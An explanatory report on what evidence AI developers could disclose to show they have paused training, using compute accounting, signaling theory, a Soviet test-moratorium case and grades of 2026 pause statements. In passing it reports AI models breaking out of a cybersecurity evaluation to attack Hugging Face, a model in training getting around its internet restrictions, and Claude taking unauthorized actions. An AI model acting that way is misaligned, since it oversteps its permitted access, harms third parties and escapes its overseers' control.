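# Voluntary disclosures that could show an AI developer has paused training

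## What a developer has to show when it says it has stopped

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Training one model can occupy many thousands of accelerators for months. In August 2026, and again in September, OpenAI said that it had stopped some of this training while it repaired its safeguards. Such a statement is a halt claim, meaning a claim that a named kind of AI training has stopped at named sites from a named date. Outsiders cannot check a halt claim by looking at the developer's buildings and products, which may look the same the week after a halt as the week before because of how developers make and run their models.

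### Training, evaluation and inference on the same chips

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that encode nothing useful. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of data. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software uses the scores to update the weights.

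*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each step of RL training into three phases. In the first, called the rollout, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts. Lightweight judging programs then score the answers, which takes a negligible share of the step's time. Finally, the software calculates and applies changes to the weights, then passes the new weights to the next rollout. For a model with 32 billion weights, a typical batch size is about 8,000.

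Generating a rollout is the same operation as inference, which means running a model to produce output without changing it. It can take up half or more of the time in an RL run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 steps of training on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and found that rollouts took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the answers were lengthened to imitate extended reasoning. The test ran the phases one after another on a model much smaller than a frontier one, so the percentages may not apply to frontier training, but a large part of any RL run is the same kind of work as serving customers.

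Evaluation resembles training even more closely. The model attempts tasks and a grader scores them, as in RL training, but only training then updates the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a monitor might look for these updates directly, as changes to the values in a chip's memory, and estimates that such a tool could take up to three years to develop. It rejects an easier marker, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, because at least one developer has trained a large model at the low precision that people associate with inference.

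Training and inference can run on the same chips. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes sharing GPUs between generation and training as the default on a single eight-GPU machine. Engineers can instead split the GPUs into two pools, but *CTRL* (2026) points out that one pool then waits whenever the other is slower. Idle chips waste money, so *CTRL* proposes a design that keeps both jobs on each GPU at once. The test recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include GPUs on which training and inference take turns, and others on which both stay loaded, with a target of a quarter, a half or three quarters of the time for training. A rule that restricts training but allows inference therefore requires some way to tell the two apart on the monitored hardware, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026)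 observes.

When a developer stops an RL run, the accelerators usually go to the next job in the queue. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) repeats earlier advice that developers should plan in advance how to use the vacant computing capacity for other projects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's new safeguards used chips too, with monitoring taking roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. An electricity meter at the site boundary would register a change only if the new mix of work drew noticeably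 less power than the old one.

A lack of product launches also doesn't show that a developer has stopped training, because it can train a large model without releasing it. After OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it kept for internal use, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

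### A negative claim with two halves

A developer that says it has stopped training is claiming that something did not happen, which is harder to support than most claims it might want to prove. It can only give an account of what its chips did instead, with some reason to think the account leaves nothing out, whereas it could support a claim that it ran a safety test by producing the test.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prover, who wants to show compliance with a rule, such as a halt, and a Verifier, who checks. This structure was developed mainly for agreements between states, but it fits a company's statement equally well. The Prover declares how it has used its chips. It has complied if the declared uses are accurately described and permitted by the rule, and if there are no undeclared uses.

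Either half can fail in more than one way. A job that the developer labeled "evaluation" may have updated the weights. An honestly labeled job may still be one that the halt should have covered, such as a "smaller-scale" run that most readers would call large. Undeclared training could take place on chips the Verifier knows about, during hours the declaration omits, or in a data center the Verifier doesn't know about. A complete disclosure rules out both kinds of undeclared training by covering every site and chip the developer could use, including rented ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around some hardware checks.

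A developer that meant to cheat would need only one of these openings and would presumably pick the one where detection was least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point. If a Verifier would catch a mislabeled job nine times in ten but a hidden rented cluster only one time in ten, the whole arrangement would catch about one determined cheat in ten, however good the check on labels is. This approximation ignores a developer that combines small violations, such as some unreported hours and a small unlisted cluster. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold at each point.

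The size of the hidden run matters too. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as the amount that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. For example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days provide 450,000 chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips can do that much computing in four and a half days, so even a short pause at a large company can mean forgoing a serious amount of training. But a hidden run during a short pause can be much smaller. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of OpenAI's September pause at 11 days. In that time, 5,000 hidden chips would provide only 55,000 chip-days, which methods designed to detect the larger amount could miss.

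Incomplete disclosure has already been a problem in a friendlier setting. While METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was investigating the Hugging Face attack, it told OpenAI that the data it had received were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts in mid-August (METR, 2026). Readers of a published document usually can't request missing data, and even a long document may be incomplete. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

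The usual approach is a compute account, a ledger that matches all the chip-hours a developer controls to declared uses. Baker and colleagues prefer to count compute rather than electricity, data or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track.

### Who would use the evidence

Rival developers have the most direct use for evidence of a pause, since they must decide whether to pause too. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, in a passage reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Anthropic wanted verification because a company that kept training while others paused could inherit the lead. It called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous",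 in a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. A rival also needs to know when the pause ends. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A competitor that had paused to match and relied on public announcements would have stayed paused for three extra weeks.

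Governments would use the evidence to judge whether voluntary restraint is working or whether they need to legislate, and a foreign government might weigh it before restraining its own companies. Some would welcome better tools for this. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a request from 1,224 employees of frontier companies that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. But an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, *The problem with slowing down AI*, describes a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, and a government with that priority might complain if a company proved it had paused.

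For investors, a halt is first of all a delay. According to the same story, Anthropic and OpenAI are heading for potentially record-breaking public offerings, though OpenAI has postponed its own beyond this year. Alaga and Schuett think a pause might cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Investors would want to know what has stopped and for how long so they could revise their valuation of the company. The public can do less with the information. It can increase or ease pressure on a company depending on whether the company seems to be keeping its word, and it will mostly rely on journalists and researchers to judge that.

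### Why a developer might volunteer it

A law or treaty can let inspectors choose which sites and records to examine, return with further questions, and count a refusal against the company. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. Readers of a voluntary disclosure have none of these powers. The developer chooses what evidence to show, and there is no agreed rule for what readers should infer from an omission.

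Alaga and Schuett compare four ways of organizing a pause, which differ in who monitors it. If the law requires the pause, a regulator with powers to investigate and fine monitors developers. Developers could instead appoint a common auditor, or sign a contract and monitor one another. A wholly voluntary pause relies only on public pressure and whistleblowers, and Alaga and Schuett say they would strictly prefer any of the other schemes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly judges that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

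Voluntary disclosure has the advantage that a developer can begin it now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei making this argument in September 2026. He said that laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly, so companies should meanwhile set standards together, with outside evaluators embedded in each company to make the arrangement verifiable. Purpose-built verification hardware is not ready either, and expert estimates in the UN board's brief for developing it range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

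A developer that pauses has its own reason to prove it, because rivals will not match a pause they do not believe in. How much the proof helps depends on what the rivals want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. If that were exactly right, evidence of a halt would be useless for this purpose, because rivals would keep training anyway.

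Evidence can change a rival's decision only if the rival would rather pause alongside a developer that has really stopped than race ahead alone. Let G be what the rival would gain by pausing instead of carrying on if the developer has really stopped, and L what it would lose if the developer is training in secret. If the rival believes the halt is real with probability p, pausing is the better choice when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p is greater than L/(G + L). A rival for which L is three times G needs to be more than 75% sure. Anthropic's conditional offer suggests that it sees itself as a rival that would prefer a joint pause, although "we expect that we would" is much weaker than a promise.

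The developer has to weigh this against what it gives away. The UN board warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity can reveal other sensitive information. Less cooperative rivals also learn from a convincing halt that they have time to catch up. An announcement without supporting evidence avoids most of these problems, but it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

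### The five disclosures

A developer can choose among five disclosures to support an announcement that it has paused training. In the table, "instrument" means the meter, log or procedure that the evidence comes from.

| Disclosure | Who produces it | Who controls the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable public statement | The developer | No instrument; the developer chooses the wording |
| Published compute usage | The developer, from its chip inventory and job records | The developer |
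| Electricity records | The utility or the data center's operator; the developer arranges their release | The utility for its billing meter; the operator for meters inside the site |
| Outside access to cluster telemetry (routine readings from chips, such as power draw and temperature) | The chips' sensors and software, with outsiders reading the results | The developer, unless outsiders attach sensors of their own |
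| Statement by an auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator for the tests; the developer for access to sites, staff and records |

Who controls a record matters because a developer can alter its own software's logs more easily than readings from a utility's billing meter. But an independent instrument may measure the wrong thing. The UN board points out that even power meters that detect tampering cannot verify what the chips are computing. A utility's figures could therefore be entirely accurate without showing whether the electricity was used to train a new model or to answer customers.

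## Telling a costly signal from cheap talk

Signaling theory deals with situations in which one party knows something that another wants to know and may have a reason to lie about it. A developer that claims to have halted training is in this position, because it knows whether it has stopped and would like rivals to think it has, whether or not that is true. Economists and political scientists have worked out when an audience should believe such a party, which depends largely on how much harder the message would be to send if it were false.

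### What a false signal has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers, who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his worked example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y*, and 1 to everyone else.

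Reaching the education threshold y* raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs the less productive workers y* and the more productive workers y*/2, so any threshold between 1 and 2 is worth reaching only for the more productive. Such a threshold separates the two groups, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone better at the job. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An employer can use a signal to tell good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more, which Spence calls a critical assumption.

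The extra cost also has to be large enough. At a threshold of 0.5, education still costs the less productive workers twice as much as the others, but they spend 0.5 to gain 1, so everyone gets it.

Suppose two developers say they have stopped training, but only one has. Each would gain $500 million if rivals believed it, and the honest one would spend $5 million compiling its records (these numbers are invented). If convincing forgeries cost $20 million, the dishonest developer pays four times as much as the honest one but still gains $480 million. The records would distinguish the two only if forging them cost more than $500 million, including any penalties the forger expects.

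The expense of a pause makes a developer's claim to have paused more credible only if outsiders can see the developer paying it. Otherwise a dishonest developer can make the same claim and avoid the expense that an honest one bears, which is the reverse of what a costly signal requires. If a developer showed outsiders that a large group of accelerators was idle, for example, a dishonest developer could match the display only by idling the same number of chips, and would then have to train elsewhere.

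In Spence's model, job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of a signal makes it credible instead. Frontier developers do have reputations to protect, because there are few of them and the same audiences will hear from them again. But this deters a developer from lying only to the extent that it expects to be found out.

### When cheap talk still informs

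Cheap talk is a message that costs the same whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose response to the message affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the messages can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer.

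A developer that wants to overstate its pause can report a range credibly even when it can't do so with an exact figure. Suppose it has stopped some share of its training, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, and wants its audience to believe a figure 10 percentage points too high. If the audience took exact figures at face value, every developer would add 10 points, so the audience can't trust them. But the developer can credibly say whether the share is above or below 30%. The audience then guesses the middle of the range, which is 15% for "below" and 65% for "above". A developer that has stopped 20% wants the audience to believe 30%, and 15% is closer to that than 65% is, so it truthfully says "below". With a bias of 25 points or more, even this two-way message is no longer credible. The example uses a standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture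 4* for economics students at MIT.

According to Wolitzky, cheap talk cannot convey any information when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A developer that only wants its rivals to pause is in roughly this position. But its public statements also reach investors, who may value the company less for pausing, and that reduces what it would gain from a false claim.

Admissions are easier to believe than boasts. In a refinement that Wolitzky describes, a sender who wants to look better than it is can credibly confess to being the worst type, because nobody would invent that. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that smaller training runs continued during its August pause. A developer trying to look as if it had stopped everything would have little reason to make this up, so the admission deserves more trust than the accompanying claim that other runs had stopped.

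Real statements are rarely cheap talk in the strict sense, where a sender can lie without direct cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and, at the other, models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A company's public statement falls somewhere between the two, particularly if the company is legally liable for misleading investors.

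### What silence means

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the models that rule out lying to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). These models lead to a conclusion that economists call unraveling, which applies to developers that publish nothing.

Suppose every developer has a record that an expert would score from 0, for no halt, to 100, for a complete one, and all scores are equally common. Each developer can publish its record or withhold it, but cannot alter it. If the audience assumed that a silent developer would score 50, the average, every developer above 50 would publish to get the credit it deserved. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the lowest scores have a reason to stay silent, and the audience takes silence as an admission that training never stopped.

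This reasoning holds only if publishing does the developer no harm. Suppose publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 20 points, perhaps because rivals can learn from the record how much computing capacity it has. A developer with a score of 40 then gets a net 20 by publishing. If everyone below 40 stays silent, their average score is also 20, so developers above 40 publish and those below don't. Readers can then infer only that a silent developer scores below 40, and some silent developers have stopped a good part of their training. If the harm were worth 50 points or more, nobody would publish.

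The audience must also know that the developer has a record to withhold. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of all developers never kept suitable records, and outsiders can't tell which. A silent developer might be hiding a bad record or have nothing to show. Allowing for both, the audience rates silent developers at about 41, so any developer whose record scores lower does better by staying silent.

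Both conditions are likely to fail for AI developers today. Publishing details of a data center can expose commercial secrets, and few outsiders know what logs a company keeps or for how long. A developer can partly fix the second problem by announcing, before any pause, which records it keeps and when it will publish them. If it then misses a scheduled report, outsiders know that it had records and chose not to publish them.

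### Four ways to put a price on a promise

Political scientists adapted signaling theory to threats and promises between governments. James Fearon's 1997 article distinguished tying hands, in which a government makes it costly to go back on its word later, from sinking costs, in which it incurs a cost up front that it cannot recover. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. These two distinctions give four combinations, so he added the two that were missing. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recoup them by keeping its word.

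CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The last column of the table adds hypothetical examples for a halt in training.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | CSET's example for AI | Hypothetical version for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | A contract with a fine for training during the halt |
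| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities | A fee to cancel rented computing capacity |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centers | Monthly payments to outside monitors |
| Reducible costs | At once | Recoups the cost by keeping its word | Investments in AI models that are easier to interpret | A deposit that a third party returns if the halt holds |

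Many real actions combine several mechanisms. In Quek's example, when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost.

Quek also tested how people react to each mechanism. He asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and told each of them that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. For sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at the low cost and 4.27 at the high cost. Tied hands and installment costs showed the same pattern, with low-cost signals no more convincing than those with no cost, although the effect of installment costs was weak. Only reducible costs raised the rating at both levels, from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at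 the low cost and 4.95 at the high cost.

The participants were online volunteers judging an imaginary threat of war, and a rival AI company judging a promise to stop may react differently. The results also concern what people find convincing, which may differ from what should convince them. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a threat with no cost attached found it credible. A developer may therefore benefit from an announcement alone, even when signaling theory gives the audience little reason to believe it.

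CSET's examples also need care because its definition of costly signals doesn't fit all types equally well. It defines them as statements or actions for which the sender is penalized if it backs down, which describes tied hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender pays whether or not it backs down. Chip accounting, for instance, counts as an installment cost because a developer must keep paying for it, but a dishonest developer would pay for the software too. Whatever the timing of the payments, the accounts distinguish an honest developer from a dishonest one only if they would expose hidden training, or if making them look clean despite it would be very expensive.

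In its case study of private companies, *Decoding Intentions* praises Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, which meant giving up revenue. Outsiders could see that the product was missing from the market, but they could not have seen a decision to stop training the model behind it, so a delayed release is much easier to signal than a training halt. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, and that signaling can conflict with privacy and security.

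### Why a dishonest sender may pay more

In Spence's example, both groups of workers gain the same amount by reaching the threshold. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case where a dishonest sender has more to gain than an honest one. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those adversaries do not start a war to stop it getting the technology.

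Their model has two possible types of United States, restrained and aggressive. Let c be the cost of a preventive war to the United States, and V what an aggressive United States would gain by exploiting its AI once the AI was built. A restrained government would accept a cost of up to c for a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive one would accept up to V + c, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so the adversary can't use that cost to tell them apart. Patell and Guest find that installment costs have a similar weakness.

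The same reasoning applies to companies. If rivals pause in response to an honest developer's halt, that developer avoids falling behind. A developer that falsely claims to have halted also pulls ahead, so it may be willing to spend more to look as if it has paused. Large donations to safety research or an expensive advertising campaign about the pause would therefore be poor evidence, because a developer that is still training could fund them just as easily.

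With tying hands, by contrast, even an aggressive government in the model prefers to keep its promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least V. The adversary still can't tell which type of government it faces, but it no longer needs to. Similarly, an AI developer's rivals want to know whether training has stopped, even if the developer stopped only because it feared the penalty.

Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would be large enough. They describe a power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous today becomes trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power, and a type shift problem, in which a government that is sincere now may change its aims or lose office. They are also unsure that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They explore several remedies, including a deposit that a third party would keep if the United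 States broke its word. For example, the United States might place many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing the host could seize or destroy them. They concede that such arrangements are speculative and that an aggressive power might take the deposit back by force.

A company claiming a halt has less to prove than a state promising restraint, because the claim concerns what the company is doing now rather than what it would do after its situation had changed drastically. The type shift problem mainly affects promises about how long a halt will last. The power shift problem remains if hidden training could produce a lead so valuable that the company would willingly pay any fine. Patell and Guest also face a completeness problem, since adversaries would have to be sure they knew about every AI system.

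They argue that a signal can work without removing all doubt. An adversary already unsure whether the United States could or would dominate it may need only a little reassurance to decide against war. A rival deciding whether to match a pause may likewise need only a little reassurance.

### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. She argues that statements of commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they must be reliably connected to how the companies making them behave. Four questions help to judge how fakeable a disclosure is.

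Spence distinguishes signals, which the sender can alter, from indices, which it cannot. A developer's own job log is a signal in this sense. A reading from a meter that someone else controls is closer to an index, although the developer can still influence it by changing what it runs.

**What would a forgery require?** The developer would need money and engineering time to produce false records, and might also have to give up computing capacity to make them look right. Each additional person involved would increase the risk that someone talks. Editing one spreadsheet may take one employee, while keeping several sets of records consistent with a false story could take dozens.

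**Who would be punished if the disclosure were exposed as a lie?** A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, who may never have known about the lie. An executive who signed a false statement, or an auditor who approved it, could lose their career. An outside organization, such as a utility, that would suffer from a scandal and gains nothing from the pause has little reason to help with a forgery.

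The credibility of a disclosure depends partly on how soon a lie would be exposed. If the truth about an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September took a year to emerge, rivals would have made their decisions long before then, and the developer would have used whatever it had secretly trained.

The answers combine into a rough calculation. A forgery is worthwhile if the gain is greater than the cost of producing it plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the invented example from before, the gain is $500 million and the forgery costs $20 million. If the penalty is $1 billion and the chance of detection is 30%, the forger expects to pay $320 million and goes ahead. The chance of detection has to exceed 48% to deter the forger. If the penalty would come so late that the company discounts it by half, the chance has to exceed 96%.

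Rosenstock warns that people who know a signal earns them credit may find ways to produce it without the behavior it is meant to show. A type of record that nobody has yet had a reason to forge could become much less reliable once rivals and governments start to use it as evidence.

### From evidence to belief

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the developer has paused training, divided by the probability of seeing it if the developer has not. Multiplying the initial odds that the developer has paused by this ratio gives the updated odds.

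In an example with invented figures, suppose 95% of developers that had stopped training would announce it, and 80% of those that had not stopped would make the same announcement. The ratio of these two rates is 95/80, or about 1.19, so someone who began with a 50% belief in the halt (odds of one to one) should move only to 54%. Now suppose outsiders would see some better evidence in 90% of real halts and 10% of false ones. The ratio is 9, and the same person, also starting from 50%, should move to 90%.

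| Evidence | Seen if stopped | Seen if not stopped | Likelihood ratio | Belief if seen (from 50%) | Belief if absent (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Stronger evidence | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Evidence that few honest developers can afford | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% | 44% |

The last column shows how to interpret a missing disclosure. Almost every developer that paused training would announce it, so the lack of an announcement suggests that training continues, even though an announcement is only weak evidence of a pause. The disclosure in the bottom row is strong evidence of a pause, but most honest developers find it too burdensome to make, so its absence is only weak evidence that training continues. This is another form of the effect that disclosure costs have on unraveling.

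A disclosure is stronger evidence of a pause when making it would be costly for a developer that is still training, as Spence's condition requires, because such a developer is then less likely to make it. It should cost little for a developer that has stopped, since a high cost would also deter honest disclosures and so weaken the evidence.

How sure someone ends up also depends on how sure they were before seeing the evidence. A rival that starts at 50% and will pause only if it is more than 75% sure would act on the stronger evidence but not on the announcement alone. If it started at 10%, the stronger evidence would bring it only to 50%. There is no record of past halts from which to measure these percentages for real AI developers, so anyone who uses the method has to estimate them. The four questions mainly help to estimate how often a developer that was still training could produce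 the same evidence. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, provided that one forgery would not produce both pieces.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, extended the moratorium several times while the United States went on testing in Nevada. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and said that the Soviets had sped up their testing just before it began.

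In May 1986, the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to let American seismologists install instruments near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The first station began recording that July.

The arrangement does well on most of the four questions. American scientists ran the instruments. The Soviets would have had to keep any explosions very small or test somewhere else to produce a false record of quiet, losing much of the benefit of secret testing. Gorbachev had made the moratorium a personal initiative, so exposure would have embarrassed him directly. Seismic waves from the test site would have reached the stations quickly, although the scientists would have needed longer to interpret them.

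The instruments might have missed a very small explosion, or a larger one muffled by an underground cavity. They were close to only one test site, Semipalatinsk, and the Soviets had another on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismometers also could not detect weapons design in a laboratory, or show whether the Soviets had merely finished the tests they needed for the time being. Distant seismic stations could already detect larger explosions, so the decision to admit the Americans may have been more informative than the new readings. A government planning secret tests at Semipalatinsk would have had good reason to keep them out.

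The evidence did not persuade the United States to join the Soviet halt. The Reagan administration held that the country had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, and better proof of the halt did not address that argument. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, shortly after the first American test of the year, and had the American seismologists switch off their instruments during Soviet tests. The Soviets had controlled the seismologists' access all along, though not the seismometers themselves. Distant stations could still detect the larger explosions. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, so outsiders who lose access to a data center may have no other way to tell that training has started again.

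## Writing a halt statement that can be checked

A developer has to say exactly what it has stopped before anyone can test its halt claim against a meter reading or a job log. Developers train many models at once, in several stages and often at several sites, and they can stop some of this work while continuing the rest. AI training therefore has no dividing line as clear as that of the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing, which any Soviet nuclear explosion would have broken.

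Vague wording makes a developer's statement hard to contradict. If a developer says only that it has "slowed frontier development", almost any electricity record would be consistent with that statement, whether the developer had stopped most of its training or hardly any. The record's likelihood ratio would therefore be close to 1.

### What the statement needs

A halt statement should give:

- the activity that has stopped, such as pre-training, RL training or both
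- the models and the sites it covers, including rented capacity
- the date and hour when the last affected job stopped, with a time zone
- every exception, with a limit on its size
- the condition for resuming
- a promise to announce any resumption within a fixed time

The word "training" is too broad for a halt statement, because a developer that has stopped RL training may still be pre-training its next model on many thousands of accelerators. Outsiders also can't easily apply the phrase "our most capable models", because they don't know which unreleased models a company has. A developer that doesn't want to name those models can instead use a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training). But a new model starts at zero FLOP and stays below any threshold until its training is well advanced, so the statement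 also has to limit training that continues below the threshold.

That limit should apply to total training compute rather than to each run. If a developer exempts every training run smaller than 10²³ FLOP, it could divide a large job into a hundred exempt runs, each starting from the weights the last one produced. If it instead promises to keep all remaining training below 10²³ FLOP a week, it can use only about 400 accelerators for training, assuming each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company with 100,000 accelerators would have to show that the rest were not being used for training.

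Without a list of sites, nobody knows which meters or clusters to examine. A company worried about attackers could publish only the regions and give the addresses to an auditor in confidence.

The hour matters because outsiders will compare readings from before and after the halt. If a developer gives only the date, the start of an 11-day pause is uncertain by up to a day, or 9% of the pause. Developers should also report when the jobs stopped, not when managers decided to stop them. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected this in under 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and someone canceled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Stopping every job in a large company could take longer.

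An outsider should be able to tell whether the developer has met its condition for resuming. "When we are confident" fails this test, since only the developer knows how confident it is. The developer could promise to wait until a named committee has approved a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. If the developer publishes the safety case and the date of approval, outsiders will know that any restart before that date broke the promise.

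If a developer commits to announcing any resumption within 24 hours, a rival that trusts the developer and has heard nothing can assume that training was still off a day ago. Without a deadline, the rival can't tell from the developer's silence whether the halt is still on.

### How the pauses of 2026 measure up

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 to repair their safeguards, and neither was trying to persuade rivals to stop. OpenAI wrote in August that it wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code.

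In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic distinguished two kinds of pacing. A company paces itself when it puts safety ahead of speed, while pacing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry. Anthropic said that field-wide pacing should be "legible and verifiable", but it counted its own pauses as the first kind. The announcements were therefore not written for outsiders to check, though the grades below measure how much an outsider could check.

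| Element | OpenAI: two-week RL pause | OpenAI: hold on largest RL run | OpenAI: September pause | Anthropic: pause in RL environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Yes: RL training | Yes: one RL run | Partly: accounts differ | Partly: "higher-risk" environments |
| Models | Partly: latest models "intended for deployment" | Partly: future versions of Astra | Partly: "most capable" models | Partly: pre-release models |
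| Sites | No | No | No | No |
| Start | No | No | Date only, confirmed afterwards | No |
| Exceptions | Implied only | Partly: smaller runs, with no size limit | Implied only | Implied only |
| Condition for resuming | None; already over | Partly: better safeguards and evidence of alignment | Partly: flaw fixed, company "confident" | Partly: manual review or a new classifier |
| Promise to announce resumption | None; already over | No; announced after 4 days | No; announced after 22 days | No; most RL had already resumed |

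OpenAI did not say when its two-week pause began. Its August 18 announcement gives only the length, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, adds only that the pause came after the attack on Hugging Face. If the pause lasted exactly 14 days and was over by August 18, it started between the July attack and August 4. Someone with daily electricity figures for July and August would have to guess which two weeks to compare with the rest.

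On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The two-week pause also covered some training for Astra, but OpenAI has not explained how the two measures overlapped.

Because OpenAI described its pause using the words "intended for deployment", the pause would not cover RL training on an internal research model, such as the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face attack. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Since RL rollouts are a form of inference, this probably interrupted some RL training, which may have included training on internal research models. But OpenAI said only that it restored a limited path for running code "fairly quickly"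 and then reviewed each workload separately.

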